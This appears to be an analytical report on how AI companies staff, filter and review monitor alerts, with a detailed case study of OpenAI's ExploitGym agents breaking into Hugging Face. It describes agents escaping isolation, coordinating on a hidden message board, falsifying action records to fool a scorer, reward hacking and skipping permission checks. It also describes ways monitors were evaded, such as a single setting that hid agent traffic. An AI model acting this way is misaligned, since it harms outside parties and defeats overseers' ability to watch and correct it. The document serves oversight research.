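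Amodei said that Anthropic had raised the standard it required before training, and some of the work in the second move was new, such as building highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. The second move therefore doesn't by itself show that the first one failed. But needing another emergency transfer within eight months suggests that Anthropic's permanent teams hadn't grown enough to do this work alone.

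### How much work the April move added

Anthropic doesn't publish the hours that its engineers spent on the April effort, so these figures are rough estimates. If all 150 worked full time from early April to early July, they supplied 450 person-months. New arrivals are slow at first, and if each worked at half speed for the first two weeks, that subtracts about 37 person-months. If one experienced security engineer for every ten newcomers spent half of the three months helping them, that subtracts about 23 more and leaves about 390.

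Security received only part of this, since some of the engineers went to reliability and privacy. An even split would have given each area 130 person-months. The estimate excludes the researchers who rotated out of training, because their number is unknown.

Permanent hires start later than staff moved from product work, but they stay in security. The table compares the April move with hiring 60 security specialists, on the assumption that each takes four months to recruit and then works at half speed for three months.

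| Months after the decision | Useful person-months from 150 engineers moved for three months | Useful person-months from 60 permanent hires |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 390 | 0 |
| 6 | 390 | 60 |
| 12 | 390 | 390 |
| 24 | 390 | 1,110 |

The first row matters most for a company that has just discovered its clusters are open to the internet, while the last row matters most for one that expects its models to become more dangerous every few months. The two options also work well together, because borrowed engineers can close the most urgent gaps while the company recruits.

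Assuming each of the 150 engineers earned $500,000 a year, their salaries for three months came to about $19 million, around 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic would have paid those salaries anyway, but it lost the features the engineers would otherwise have built. The pressure to move them back to product work grows each month because more features go unbuilt.

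By the same method, the more than 100 people moved in November would supply at least 140 person-months over six weeks. If they stayed for a year, they would supply at least 1,200.

### Work that suits temporary staff

Product engineers reassigned to security are well suited to closing access. To block outbound traffic, for example, a company has to find out which connections each service needs, permit those and test that nothing breaks. The engineers who built a service can often identify those connections faster than a security specialist who has never seen its code. Many teams can do this at once, and each can tell when it has finished.

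Judging a model's behaviour is harder to hand over to product engineers, since even Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed flags that correctly identified faulty training environments. Researchers from the training teams are better suited to help because they know what the tasks were for, but they may be judging tasks that they or their colleagues wrote.

Temporary staff are least suited to ongoing work, such as answering alerts at night and checking new services long after the first clean-up. If a company removes 1,000 unnecessary access rights and its teams then create 50 new ones a week, it will have as many as before in 20 weeks unless it keeps reviewing them. The protection from blocking all outbound traffic by default erodes much more slowly, because new clusters start out blocked and engineers have to request exceptions. Better records of activity on each machine add to the permanent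 team's work, because they produce more alerts to investigate after the borrowed engineers leave.

### What lasted from Microsoft's security drives

Microsoft has run two much larger efforts of this kind. In January 2002, after several worms had spread through its software, Bill Gates emailed all employees telling them to put security ahead of new features. The next month, the Windows division stopped feature work for about two months while about 8,500 people took security training and searched existing code for flaws. Microsoft put the cost at around $100 million. Two months of work by 8,500 people is about 17,000 person-months, nearly 40 times the estimate for Anthropic's product engineers before any deductions.

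Even that many people missed serious flaws. In the summer of 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in a Windows networking component. Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had reviewed during the drive, contained the same flaw.

The most durable result of the stoppage was the Security Development Lifecycle, a procedure Microsoft made compulsory for most of its products in 2004. Engineers had to consider likely attacks while designing a product, run tools that look for unsafe code, and pass a security review before release. The procedure lasted because later products had to go through it, whoever was working on them.

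But Microsoft didn't permanently keep security ahead of features. In 2023, hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read the email of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The board advised the company to consider delaying new cloud features until security had improved substantially, much as Gates had done in 2002.

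Microsoft started its second drive, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. By September 2024, Microsoft said it had dedicated the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the initiative. That is the company's own figure, and it can include small contributions from many more people. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review and tied part of its senior executives' pay to it, which gave managers a personal reason to continue the work after the initial push.

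Anthropic has also adopted some lasting rules. Since the spring its clusters have blocked outbound traffic by default, and in November Mathur reported that the company was assessing the safety of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training. The traffic block needs little attention once it is in place, but each safety assessment will take up the time of people who understand both the algorithms and their risks.

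## How a company finds its own incidents, and where staffing limits it

Someone has to notice when a model gets past a company's defences. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how monitors flag suspicious transcripts for people to review. Software logs the activity, a monitor reads some of the log and raises an alert, a person judges the alert, and someone with authority acts on it.

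An incident can slip through at any step, so the chance of catching it is a product:

*chance of catching an incident = coverage × hit rate × chance of review in time × chance of correct judgement*

The share of its own incidents that a company catches is the product of four factors. The first is coverage, the share of activity that a monitor reads, which can't exceed the share that software logs. The second is the hit rate, the share of real incidents in that activity that the monitor flags. The last two factors concern people. If each factor is 80 percent, the company catches about 41 percent of its incidents.

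Hiring more reviewers raises the third factor directly. It may also raise the fourth, because reviewers with fewer alerts can spend longer on each one. It doesn't raise the first two unless some of the new hires work on the monitors.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists other ways to find incidents: informal observation by employees, monitoring of proposed code changes, ordinary security monitoring and reports from outside users. If one channel catches 30 percent of incidents and an independent one catches 20 percent, together they catch 44 percent. But the channels are rarely independent. For example, the monitor and employees are both likely to miss an agent running overnight in a part of a cluster that few people check.

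### An illustrative staffing calculation

Suppose a company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a day, and 10 of them contain something serious. A monitor that reads every session flags 9 of those 10 and raises 1,000 false alarms. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any company with rare incidents and a lot of activity.

The monitor wrongly flags only one ordinary session in a thousand, which is very accurate by most standards. Yet fewer than 1 percent of its alerts are real, because ordinary sessions far outnumber serious ones. Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, traces its application to intrusion alerts back more than two decades and describes it as still a main cause of alert fatigue.

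If a person needs 15 minutes to judge an alert, reviewing all 1,009 alerts from one day takes 252 hours, which is a day's work for about 32 people on eight-hour shifts. Covering weekends raises that to about 44 employees, not counting cover for holidays and illness. A company with ten reviewers can check 320 alerts a day. If they work in random order, they reach about 3 of the 10 serious cases.

| Arrangement | Alerts raised | Alerts reviewed | Serious cases reached |
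|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers | 1,009 | 320 | 2.9 |
| Twenty reviewers | 1,009 | 640 | 5.7 |
| Ten reviewers, half as many false alarms | 509 | 320 | 5.7 |
| Twenty reviewers, half as many false alarms | 509 | 509 | 9.0 |
| Ten reviewers, five minutes an alert | 1,009 | 960 | 8.6 |
| Ten reviewers, monitor reads a random half of sessions | about 505 | 320 | 2.9 |
| Thirty-two reviewers, monitor reads a random half of sessions | about 505 | about 505 | 4.5 |

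Doubling the staff and halving the false alarms help almost equally. The cheaper option depends on the company, but a few engineers who improve the monitor could help as much as ten more reviewers.

The fifth row's favourable result assumes that people judge as well in five minutes as in fifteen. If the shorter reviews led them to recognise only half the serious cases they saw, the company would catch about 4 instead of 8.6.

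The last two rows are less obvious. Ten reviewers find the same number of incidents whether the monitor scans every session or a random half, because they check 320 alerts either way and the same small fraction are real. Wider coverage only adds alerts that nobody reads. Once there are enough reviewers to check every alert, coverage sets the limit. If the monitor scans only half the sessions, extra staff can't find the incidents in the other half.

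Software could rank the alerts by severity so that reviewers don't work in random order. If it put eight of the nine real ones in the top 320, ten people would reach those eight. A ranking that good would help about as much as tripling the staff. But a bad ranking can be worse than none, since it can put an unfamiliar kind of incident at the bottom of the list every day.

### How much the monitors read

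Monitoring coverage is uneven. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, gives the rates at which Anthropic sampled its internal traffic. One monitor covered all the extended reasoning that models produced in common agent tools. Another, which also received the instructions behind each action, covered 25 percent of the consequential actions in common coding tools, 0.2 percent of other traffic in which a model used tools, and about 0.02 percent of everything else.

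A monitor that reads a small sample of sessions can detect repeated misbehavior but will usually miss a single event. If it reads 0.2 percent of sessions and a model misbehaves in ten, the monitor has a 2 percent chance of reading at least one of those ten. The model would have to misbehave in about 350 sessions for that chance to reach 50 percent. If the monitor reads 25 percent of sessions, ten are enough for a 94 percent chance.

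Sampling saves computing power. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers often use lightweight monitors broadly and keep the strongest ones for risky activity. This is sensible if the company knows where the risk is. Monitoring a large share of traffic is weak evidence that a company is covering its riskiest activity. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1 percent of its traffic went unmonitored, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cyber evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

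One incident at Anthropic shows how a company can learn of a problem without a monitor. According to the blogger, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. Old instructions caused it to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this, and having more reviewers would not have changed that.

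The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another gap, which lasted eleven months. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on traffic from outside contractors who rated its models' answers. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so reviewers saw no alerts and had no sign that any were missing. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept. Apart from deliberate tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

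Finding such gaps requires staff, but not many. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, the system missed all calls to sub-agents, and changing a single setting could make an agent's traffic look like something the monitor didn't need to read. Simple tricks also reliably caused the monitors to ignore bad behaviour, even after a warning about the attack. A company that spends its whole staffing budget on reading alerts would miss these flaws.

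Anthropic has since extended its monitoring, which it said covered most other forms of internal use of its frontier agents by the end of August.

The hit rate also depends on what the monitor has access to. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found access to an agent's reasoning raised average catch rates from 52 to 80 percent. Anthropic's own training monitors reliably caught about 90 percent of the known reward hacks it tested. But when Anthropic had a model rewrite those hacks repeatedly while reading the monitor's reasoning, about 40 percent fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard, and it probably is for today's models, but it means a hit rate measured on known hacks is an optimistic estimate for new ones.

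### From 100,000 flags to 50 reviews

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, according to company reports cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people review at most about one in a million. At OpenAI, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 internal coding transcripts went on to further review.

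Reading all 100,000 of Anthropic's flags at 15 minutes each would take 625 full-time reviewers, more than five times the 119 safety staff in Olson's count. No company is likely to hire that many people for this. Anthropic instead uses software to filter out probable false alarms and summarise the rest. AI control researchers, who study how to limit the damage a misaligned model could do, then read what remains.

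Anthropic seems to have enough staff to do more than these 50 reviews a week. At 15 minutes each they take 12.5 hours, and even at two hours each they would occupy only two or three people. So the filter seems to determine which cases people see more than the number of reviewers does. This is an efficient use of experts if the filter is good, but if it discards serious cases, Anthropic could still miss them with twice as many reviewers.

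It is hard to know which is true. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review, and that it sometimes changes the filters without measuring how many real cases the new version loses. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

Checking a random sample of discarded flags is a natural remedy, but it takes a lot of labour. Suppose staff read 500 of about 100,000 flags discarded in a week, which takes three people about a week, and find nothing serious. They can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.6 percent of the discarded flags are serious, which still allows for about 600 serious cases a week. To bring that limit down to 10, they would have to read 30,000 flags and again find nothing serious.

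Pistillo and colleagues propose a cheaper test. The company would plant known faults, such as a code change with a hidden back door, among its agents' ordinary work and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto security staff's X-ray screens. If 30 of 100 planted faults got through, the company would know that its monitors and reviewers together often miss faults, and could trace where each one was missed. People and models may behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results would probably look better than the company's usual performance. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and his colleagues work, has run tests of this kind on automated monitors at both companies, but neither company has published one that includes its human reviewers.

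Review also has to be quick. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is new. That is fast enough to find a recurring problem in a model's behavior, but much too slow to stop an agent that finishes its work in an afternoon.

Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy. Their example is an OpenAI case disclosed in September, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Almost 90 percent of the delay came after the review began, so extra reviewers could have saved at most three minutes. OpenAI's rule from August allows 30 minutes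 before a pause for the most serious alarms, though this alarm may not have been in that category.

A sudden surge of alerts is a better argument for spare staff. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reviewing 50 a week, the backlog would take nearly two years to clear. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company would speed up in an emergency. The flags would also be closely related, so someone who understands the first 20 can often stop the whole group of agents without reading the rest. But the surge could cause staff to miss an unrelated alert that arrived the same day, and the company would still need people to work out afterwards what each agent had done.

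### Anthropic's backlog of training environments

The best-documented case of a company getting more alerts than its staff could handle is Anthropic's review of its training environments in spring 2026. Anthropic began building tools to detect bad habits learned in training after it found, late in training Claude Sonnet 3.7, that the model tended to cheat. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training.

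Coverage was therefore complete, at least on paper, but as mentioned earlier, faults were arriving faster than the company could filter or fix them.

A queue of this kind grows even when the shortfall is small. Suppose monitors flag 100 environments a week and staff can settle 80. After ten weeks, 200 are waiting, and if those environments stay in use, the model keeps training on them. Hiring enough people to settle 100 a week would stop the queue from growing but would not shrink it. To clear the backlog, the company needs extra capacity for a while or fewer newly flagged environments.

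Anthropic chose to reduce arrivals with its month-long freeze in April. In the invented example, a freeze would let the same staff clear the backlog in two and a half weeks.

The freeze also brought in more labour. While the owners of the environments couldn't submit new tasks, Anthropic asked them to test and repair their existing work.

Staff flagged more than 10 percent of environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings. After repair, each needed a new certification before a training run could use it. Anthropic also set a common specification for rewards and environments, partly because it had found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning. Such training can teach a model to hide its reasoning, which would weaken the monitors that read that reasoning. A specification prevents some faults, so reviewers have fewer to judge.

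Some reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which lowered the fourth factor in the formula. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one correct flag in five, a fifth of the detected faults remain even after they clear the whole queue. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make its flags more precise.

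Reviewers may have cleared flags too quickly because they were under pressure to keep up, in which case the shortage of people partly caused the errors. Or they may have lacked clear criteria or knowledge of the task. Anthropic doesn't say which. Its account shows that human review was a bottleneck, but it gives no figures for the reviewers, the flags or the average wait, so outsiders can't calculate how many people would have removed the bottleneck.

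### Research on alert fatigue

Security operations centres, the teams that watch for intrusions at ordinary companies, have had too many alerts for decades. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites 2023 figures from the security company Vectra AI, which reported that a team receives 4,484 alerts a day on average, can't deal with 67 percent of them and considers 83 percent to be false alarms. The ten reviewers in the worked example similarly leave 68 percent of alerts unread.

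Vectra sells detection software, so it benefits when customers think their current tools are noisy. The figures also can't be taken quite literally. If 17 percent of alerts were real and teams chose at random which alerts to ignore, each team would miss about 500 real incidents a day. Presumably, either most of the real alerts are trivial or analysts choose fairly well which ones to ignore.

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that 90 percent of alerts are false alarms and that more than 40 percent of security operations centres are understaffed. It links long hours and irrelevant alerts to burnout, resignations and more errors. An understaffed team can therefore lose capacity faster than its headcount suggests, because tired people make worse judgements before some of them leave.

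Hospitals have a similar problem with bedside monitors. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* reviews studies that found between 85 and 99.4 percent of the monitors' alarms to be invalid. It attributes fatigue to the limits of working memory, which holds about four items at once. Past that limit, people slow down, and their ability to process what they see can collapse.

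Ignoring alerts can also be rational. *99% False Positives*, a 2022 study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, is among the studies that found security analysts learn to disregard whole classes of alert that normal local activity explains. An analyst who has seen a nightly backup trigger the same warning 200 times will reasonably ignore the next one. An intruder who acts during the backup then has a good chance of going unnoticed.

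The usual example is the 2013 theft of payment-card data from the American retailer Target, where security software had raised alerts. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of AI agents to judge alerts, cites the breach as a case of real warnings lost in noise, but one case can't establish how often this happens. According to the survey of alert screening, the evidence that accuracy falls as false alarms continue comes largely from analysts' own perceptions, not from controlled measurements of their errors. The research therefore gives better evidence about the volume of alerts than about how many incidents each extra analyst would catch.

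Much of this still applies to AI companies. Serious events are rare there too, so even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms. Cyber evaluations also trigger false alarms, because a model under test is supposed to scan machines and try stolen passwords. A reviewer will therefore see many alarming transcripts of permitted behavior, and a real escape can look much the same.

The research on fatigue applies better to Anthropic's environment reviewers, who faced a growing queue, than to the researchers who read 50 filtered transcripts a week. Those researchers are unlikely to be worn down by volume and are more at risk of trusting the filter too much.

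AI companies also have an advantage over a bank's security team because they control the source of the alerts. Anthropic could freeze its environments, and any AI company can stop a training run or an evaluation until its staff understand what happened. A bank can't halt criminals' attacks while it catches up. But its analysts usually only have to decide whether an event was malicious, which is often easier than telling whether a model found a clever solution or cheated.

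### What automation takes over and what it leaves

Automation already does most of the reading, sorting and summarising, and it can also close routine alerts. *CORTEX* describes an earlier system that learned from analysts' past decisions how to dismiss harmless alerts and pass on critical ones, and that missed few real attacks. OpenAI reports that its monitors are better than its employees at spotting and reporting misbehaviour, which is plausible given how few transcripts an employee can read.

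Designers of automated analysis systems have often neglected the analysts who receive the results. *After the Breach* (2024) examined 11 such systems. Nearly all were designed to improve the quality of alerts, but only one took the analyst's time into account and only one addressed whether the analyst could interpret the result. The paper also describes a separate test of three systems, in which only one raised few enough alerts for practical use. It did so by marking the entire record of activity as malicious in a single alert, which left the analyst to find the attack.

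Software can also end a task before anyone reviews the alert, as Anthropic's classifier for escape attempts does. A slow review then leaves a task interrupted instead of letting an attack continue. Ending the whole task matters because many blocking tools stop only a single action, and an agent can immediately try another route.

Automatic blocking works only for behaviour that someone has defined in advance, and it makes false alarms more harmful because each one stops legitimate work. If the example's 1,000 daily false alarms each ended a session, researchers would soon ask for exemptions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) points out that a missed attack and a needless investigation do very different amounts of harm. People have to decide how many interrupted tasks they will accept to prevent one attack, and that decision also determines how many alerts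 the staff will receive.

Anthropic had to modify the classifier during training so that the model would not learn to evade it. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving may learn to behave well, or it may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. Someone has to check which is happening, ideally with tests the model has not seen in training.

People can also stop using their own judgement while still formally in charge. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial at Anthropic in which participants working with AI agents secretly instructed to favour a particular option chose that option 86 percent of the time. A reviewer who reads only an AI-written summary ending in "probably harmless" is in a similar position. In the one long-term study of analysts using language models in a working security centre, the analysts used the models mainly to gather context and made the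 final decisions themselves. The study recommended that such tools show evidence instead of a recommended verdict. For a reviewer at an AI company, that would mean seeing the commands the agent ran and the passage of reasoning that triggered the alert before seeing the monitor's opinion.

Automated analysis also requires money and staff time. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research used AI to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The AI analysis cost roughly $400,000, and their visit still took six days instead of the planned two. The AI agents were often unreliable, so people had to check their work.

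## The Hugging Face intrusion: what OpenAI's staff saw and when

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models can break into software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but many found ways to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Most of the agents used an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release, and a few used GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

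OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to notice that something was wrong. The table is based on the company's technical report and counts days from 11 July, when the agents first got confidential data out of Hugging Face.

| Date | What happened | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 46 before |
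| Saturday 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop | 14 before |
| Sunday 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal software store | 6 before |
| Tuesday 7 July | Cyber tests resume | 4 before |
| Saturday 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | 5 after |
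| Friday 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | 6 after |
| Sunday 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | 8 after |
| Monday 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | 9 after |

The discovery came 55 days after the first sighting. Hugging Face, a much smaller company, shut the agents out on 13 July, about two days after the first data left its servers.

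All three alerts came at a weekend, and the one on 5 July fell on the Independence Day weekend. In the time zone of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, the break-in began on a Friday evening and was largely over by Sunday night. Low weekend staffing could be part of the explanation, but OpenAI doesn't say how many people were on duty or where they were.

### The sighting in late May

The internal team had seen agents communicating with each other and agents on the internet, the two things that made the July attack possible. Forty days later, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board. The failure was therefore in escalation. In a blog post published with the report, OpenAI admitted to weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs", but it hasn't named the team or said whom the team told, if anyone.

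More staff would probably have made little difference, because the team already had the information and could have reported it in an hour or two. The team may not have realised the behaviour was worth reporting. The board had begun on 12 May, when an agent asked whether anyone could upload a missing file. A researcher could easily have taken that for harmless resourcefulness. In August OpenAI was still developing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate. It now gives unauthorised coordination between agents as an example of such behaviour.

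### The alert on 27 June

A month later, a security tool detected a scan for open connections on machines in the research environment. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test didn't need to stop.

This was mainly a failure of judgement, though an understandable one, because a hacking test is bound to produce alerts about hacking. But the agents had been instructed to exploit one specific flaw in one program, so scanning OpenAI's own network was outside their task, even if it looked normal for a cyber test.

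A staff shortage could easily have affected the investigation. Agents had gained administrator rights over the software store the previous evening, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have discovered this until 5 July, nine days later. A responder with only fifteen minutes may explain an alert and move on, without checking what else the agents have done, as a full day would allow. OpenAI hasn't said how long the investigation took, how many people worked on it or how many other alerts were waiting.

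Escalation also failed. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but the information didn't reach the leaders who handled the next alert eight days later.

### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the software store and it stopped working. Responders investigated the next day, found an account and programs that the agents had installed, and took the store offline. They had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. That is fast for a holiday weekend, so OpenAI evidently had enough people to repair the system.

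Responders treated the event as a flaw in the software store, and nobody seems to have been responsible for asking why the agents had attacked it or whether they would do so again. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board existed, and later found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. Cleaning the store did not change the model. An alignment researcher might have pointed this out, but the response leaders didn't know how significant the agents' communication was, so they had little reason to ask one.

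OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the company launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online.

A small trial might have revealed the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 22 percent of the ExploitGym tasks, and those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones agents discussed on the message board. A trial with 50 agents would have included about 11 on such tasks, and a few people could have read what they did overnight. OpenAI doesn't explain why it went straight to a large run. One possible reason is the pressure to finish tests on time, which two employees had described in emails to executives.

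### A week without an alert

OpenAI reports no alert that led anyone to respond between the restart and the end of the break-in. On 9 July its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent found another way out, and OpenAI doesn't mention anyone following up on the blocked attempt.

The main failure that week was that OpenAI didn't run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, so extra reviewers would have had nothing to review. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that the company's monitoring was inadequate and had failed to warn the researchers running the evaluation.

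OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the coding agents that employees use, and had done less for research. After the incident it required much wider coverage:

| Model activity | Monitored before the incident | Requirement by 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' use of coding agents | A "significant majority" | Included in the expanded programme, share not given |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Many runs of frontier models | All runs of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
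| Evaluations with tools | Not the tests behind the intrusion | All tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Other use of tools by Astra-class models | Not stated | All |

The new requirement does not cover less capable models, and it covers everyday tool use only for models in Astra's class. OpenAI says it aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools.

OpenAI introduced these requirements within 37 days of discovering its role in the break-in, so wider monitoring was evidently feasible. But OpenAI redirected staff and used much more computing power to do it. A larger monitoring team might have widened monitoring before July if executives had prioritized research workloads. Staffing may therefore have contributed indirectly, by delaying the extension of monitoring to these tests.

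### From Hugging Face's announcement to the discovery

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI apparently didn't suspect its own agents, although eleven days earlier it had found that some of them had taken over an internal system. ExploitGym runs were still active three days after the announcement.

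This was another failure of judgement, and a quick check might have corrected it. When OpenAI later gathered evidence for METR, a simple text search for messages on the main board found 1,196 transcripts. Searching on 16 July for connections to Hugging Face could have brought the discovery forward by up to four days. But OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, so its staff had no earlier example to make them suspicious.

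The alert that finally led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, or 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

Part of that delay may have been a staffing problem, but OpenAI doesn't say when a person first read the alert. If nobody was awake to read it, overnight cover would have shortened the delay. Better tools or a readiness to stop the tests sooner would have helped more if someone read the alert immediately but needed hours to understand it.

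The alert came from an attack on OpenAI's own systems, separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation. OpenAI discovered its own role partly by luck, though Hugging Face would probably have traced the intrusion to OpenAI eventually.

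In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally". The team did discover the attack on OpenAI's systems, but Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems.

### What OpenAI says about the causes

OpenAI doesn't name understaffing as a cause. The remedies in its report include clearer rules for escalation, named teams for each response and a clear decision about who may stop a test. These suggest it saw the problem as one of organisation and monitoring more than headcount. They also fit the events of May and early July, when the people with the important information didn't pass it on or didn't have the right colleagues involved.

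But OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that it had enough people. It gives no figures for its response staff, and it had reason to be careful about what it admitted because it was under legal scrutiny when it published the report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena earlier that week, and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes only that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the blog post published the same day uses "should have".

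### What METR and Redwood Research found

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. Many also tried to falsify the records of their actions, but METR found that they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. In their written reasoning, the agents openly discussed cheating and attacking another company. An employee who read some of it would have had a good chance of recognising the problem.

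METR also found that many of the agents, including all the main coordinators it identified, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. It couldn't establish why, but thought an outside process had probably ended their runs. OpenAI doesn't claim that its staff stopped them because of the attack, and its timeline puts the discovery more than a week later. Hugging Face then locked out the agents that remained.

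The review contains little about OpenAI's staff. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May and the response after 13 July. Virtually all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. The alert of 27 June was within the period, but OpenAI and METR had agreed on questions about models and agents, not the decisions of on-call staff.

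OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the text. METR acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, but it stands by its findings.

According to The Decoder, METR wants more access in future investigations, including the ability to run classifiers over training data to see how often similar incidents occurred. That access would help explain the agents' behaviour. To test for understaffing, an investigator would need the on-call records for 27 June and 19 July, showing how many alerts were open, who was on duty and how long each decision took.

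### Would the new monitoring have given a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents were open in their reasoning. One wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked password, "potentially outside intended scope". In the September case described earlier, a monitor flagged an agent's forbidden internet access within 15 minutes, which also suggests that the current monitoring can catch such behaviour.

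But OpenAI tested its monitors on an incident it already understood. For its review of old transcripts, it improved their ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack. It doesn't say how much the deployed system benefited from these improvements. As with Anthropic's tests on known reward hacks, the monitors would probably do worse on new kinds of incident than the result suggests.

OpenAI also doesn't identify the action that would have triggered the page. The agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they first got data out of Hugging Face, set up their new message board about 60 hours before, and broke into a system that another organisation ran on Modal, a cloud computing service, about 44 hours before. A page just over a day before the Hugging Face breach could have prevented it, but would have come after the break-in at Modal's customer.

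The number of false alarms also matters, but OpenAI doesn't give it. If a monitor wrongly sent a severe alert for one in every thousand agents, a single experiment with 20,000 agents would give staff 20 false alerts. They might then treat a real alert much as the on-call staff treated the one on 27 June.

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, the model failed to make clear that an agent's code change at Hugging Face was malicious and deceptive. OpenAI's monitors may use better instructions, but a monitor built on a similar model could make similar mistakes.

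The two reports also seem to disagree about tampering, though they may be referring to different records. METR found that at least 7 percent of its transcripts contained falsified results of the agents' actions, and that all the falsifications were small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The falsification probably wouldn't have defeated chain-of-thought monitoring in July, because the agents didn't try to hide their reasoning, but a more careful model might defeat it.

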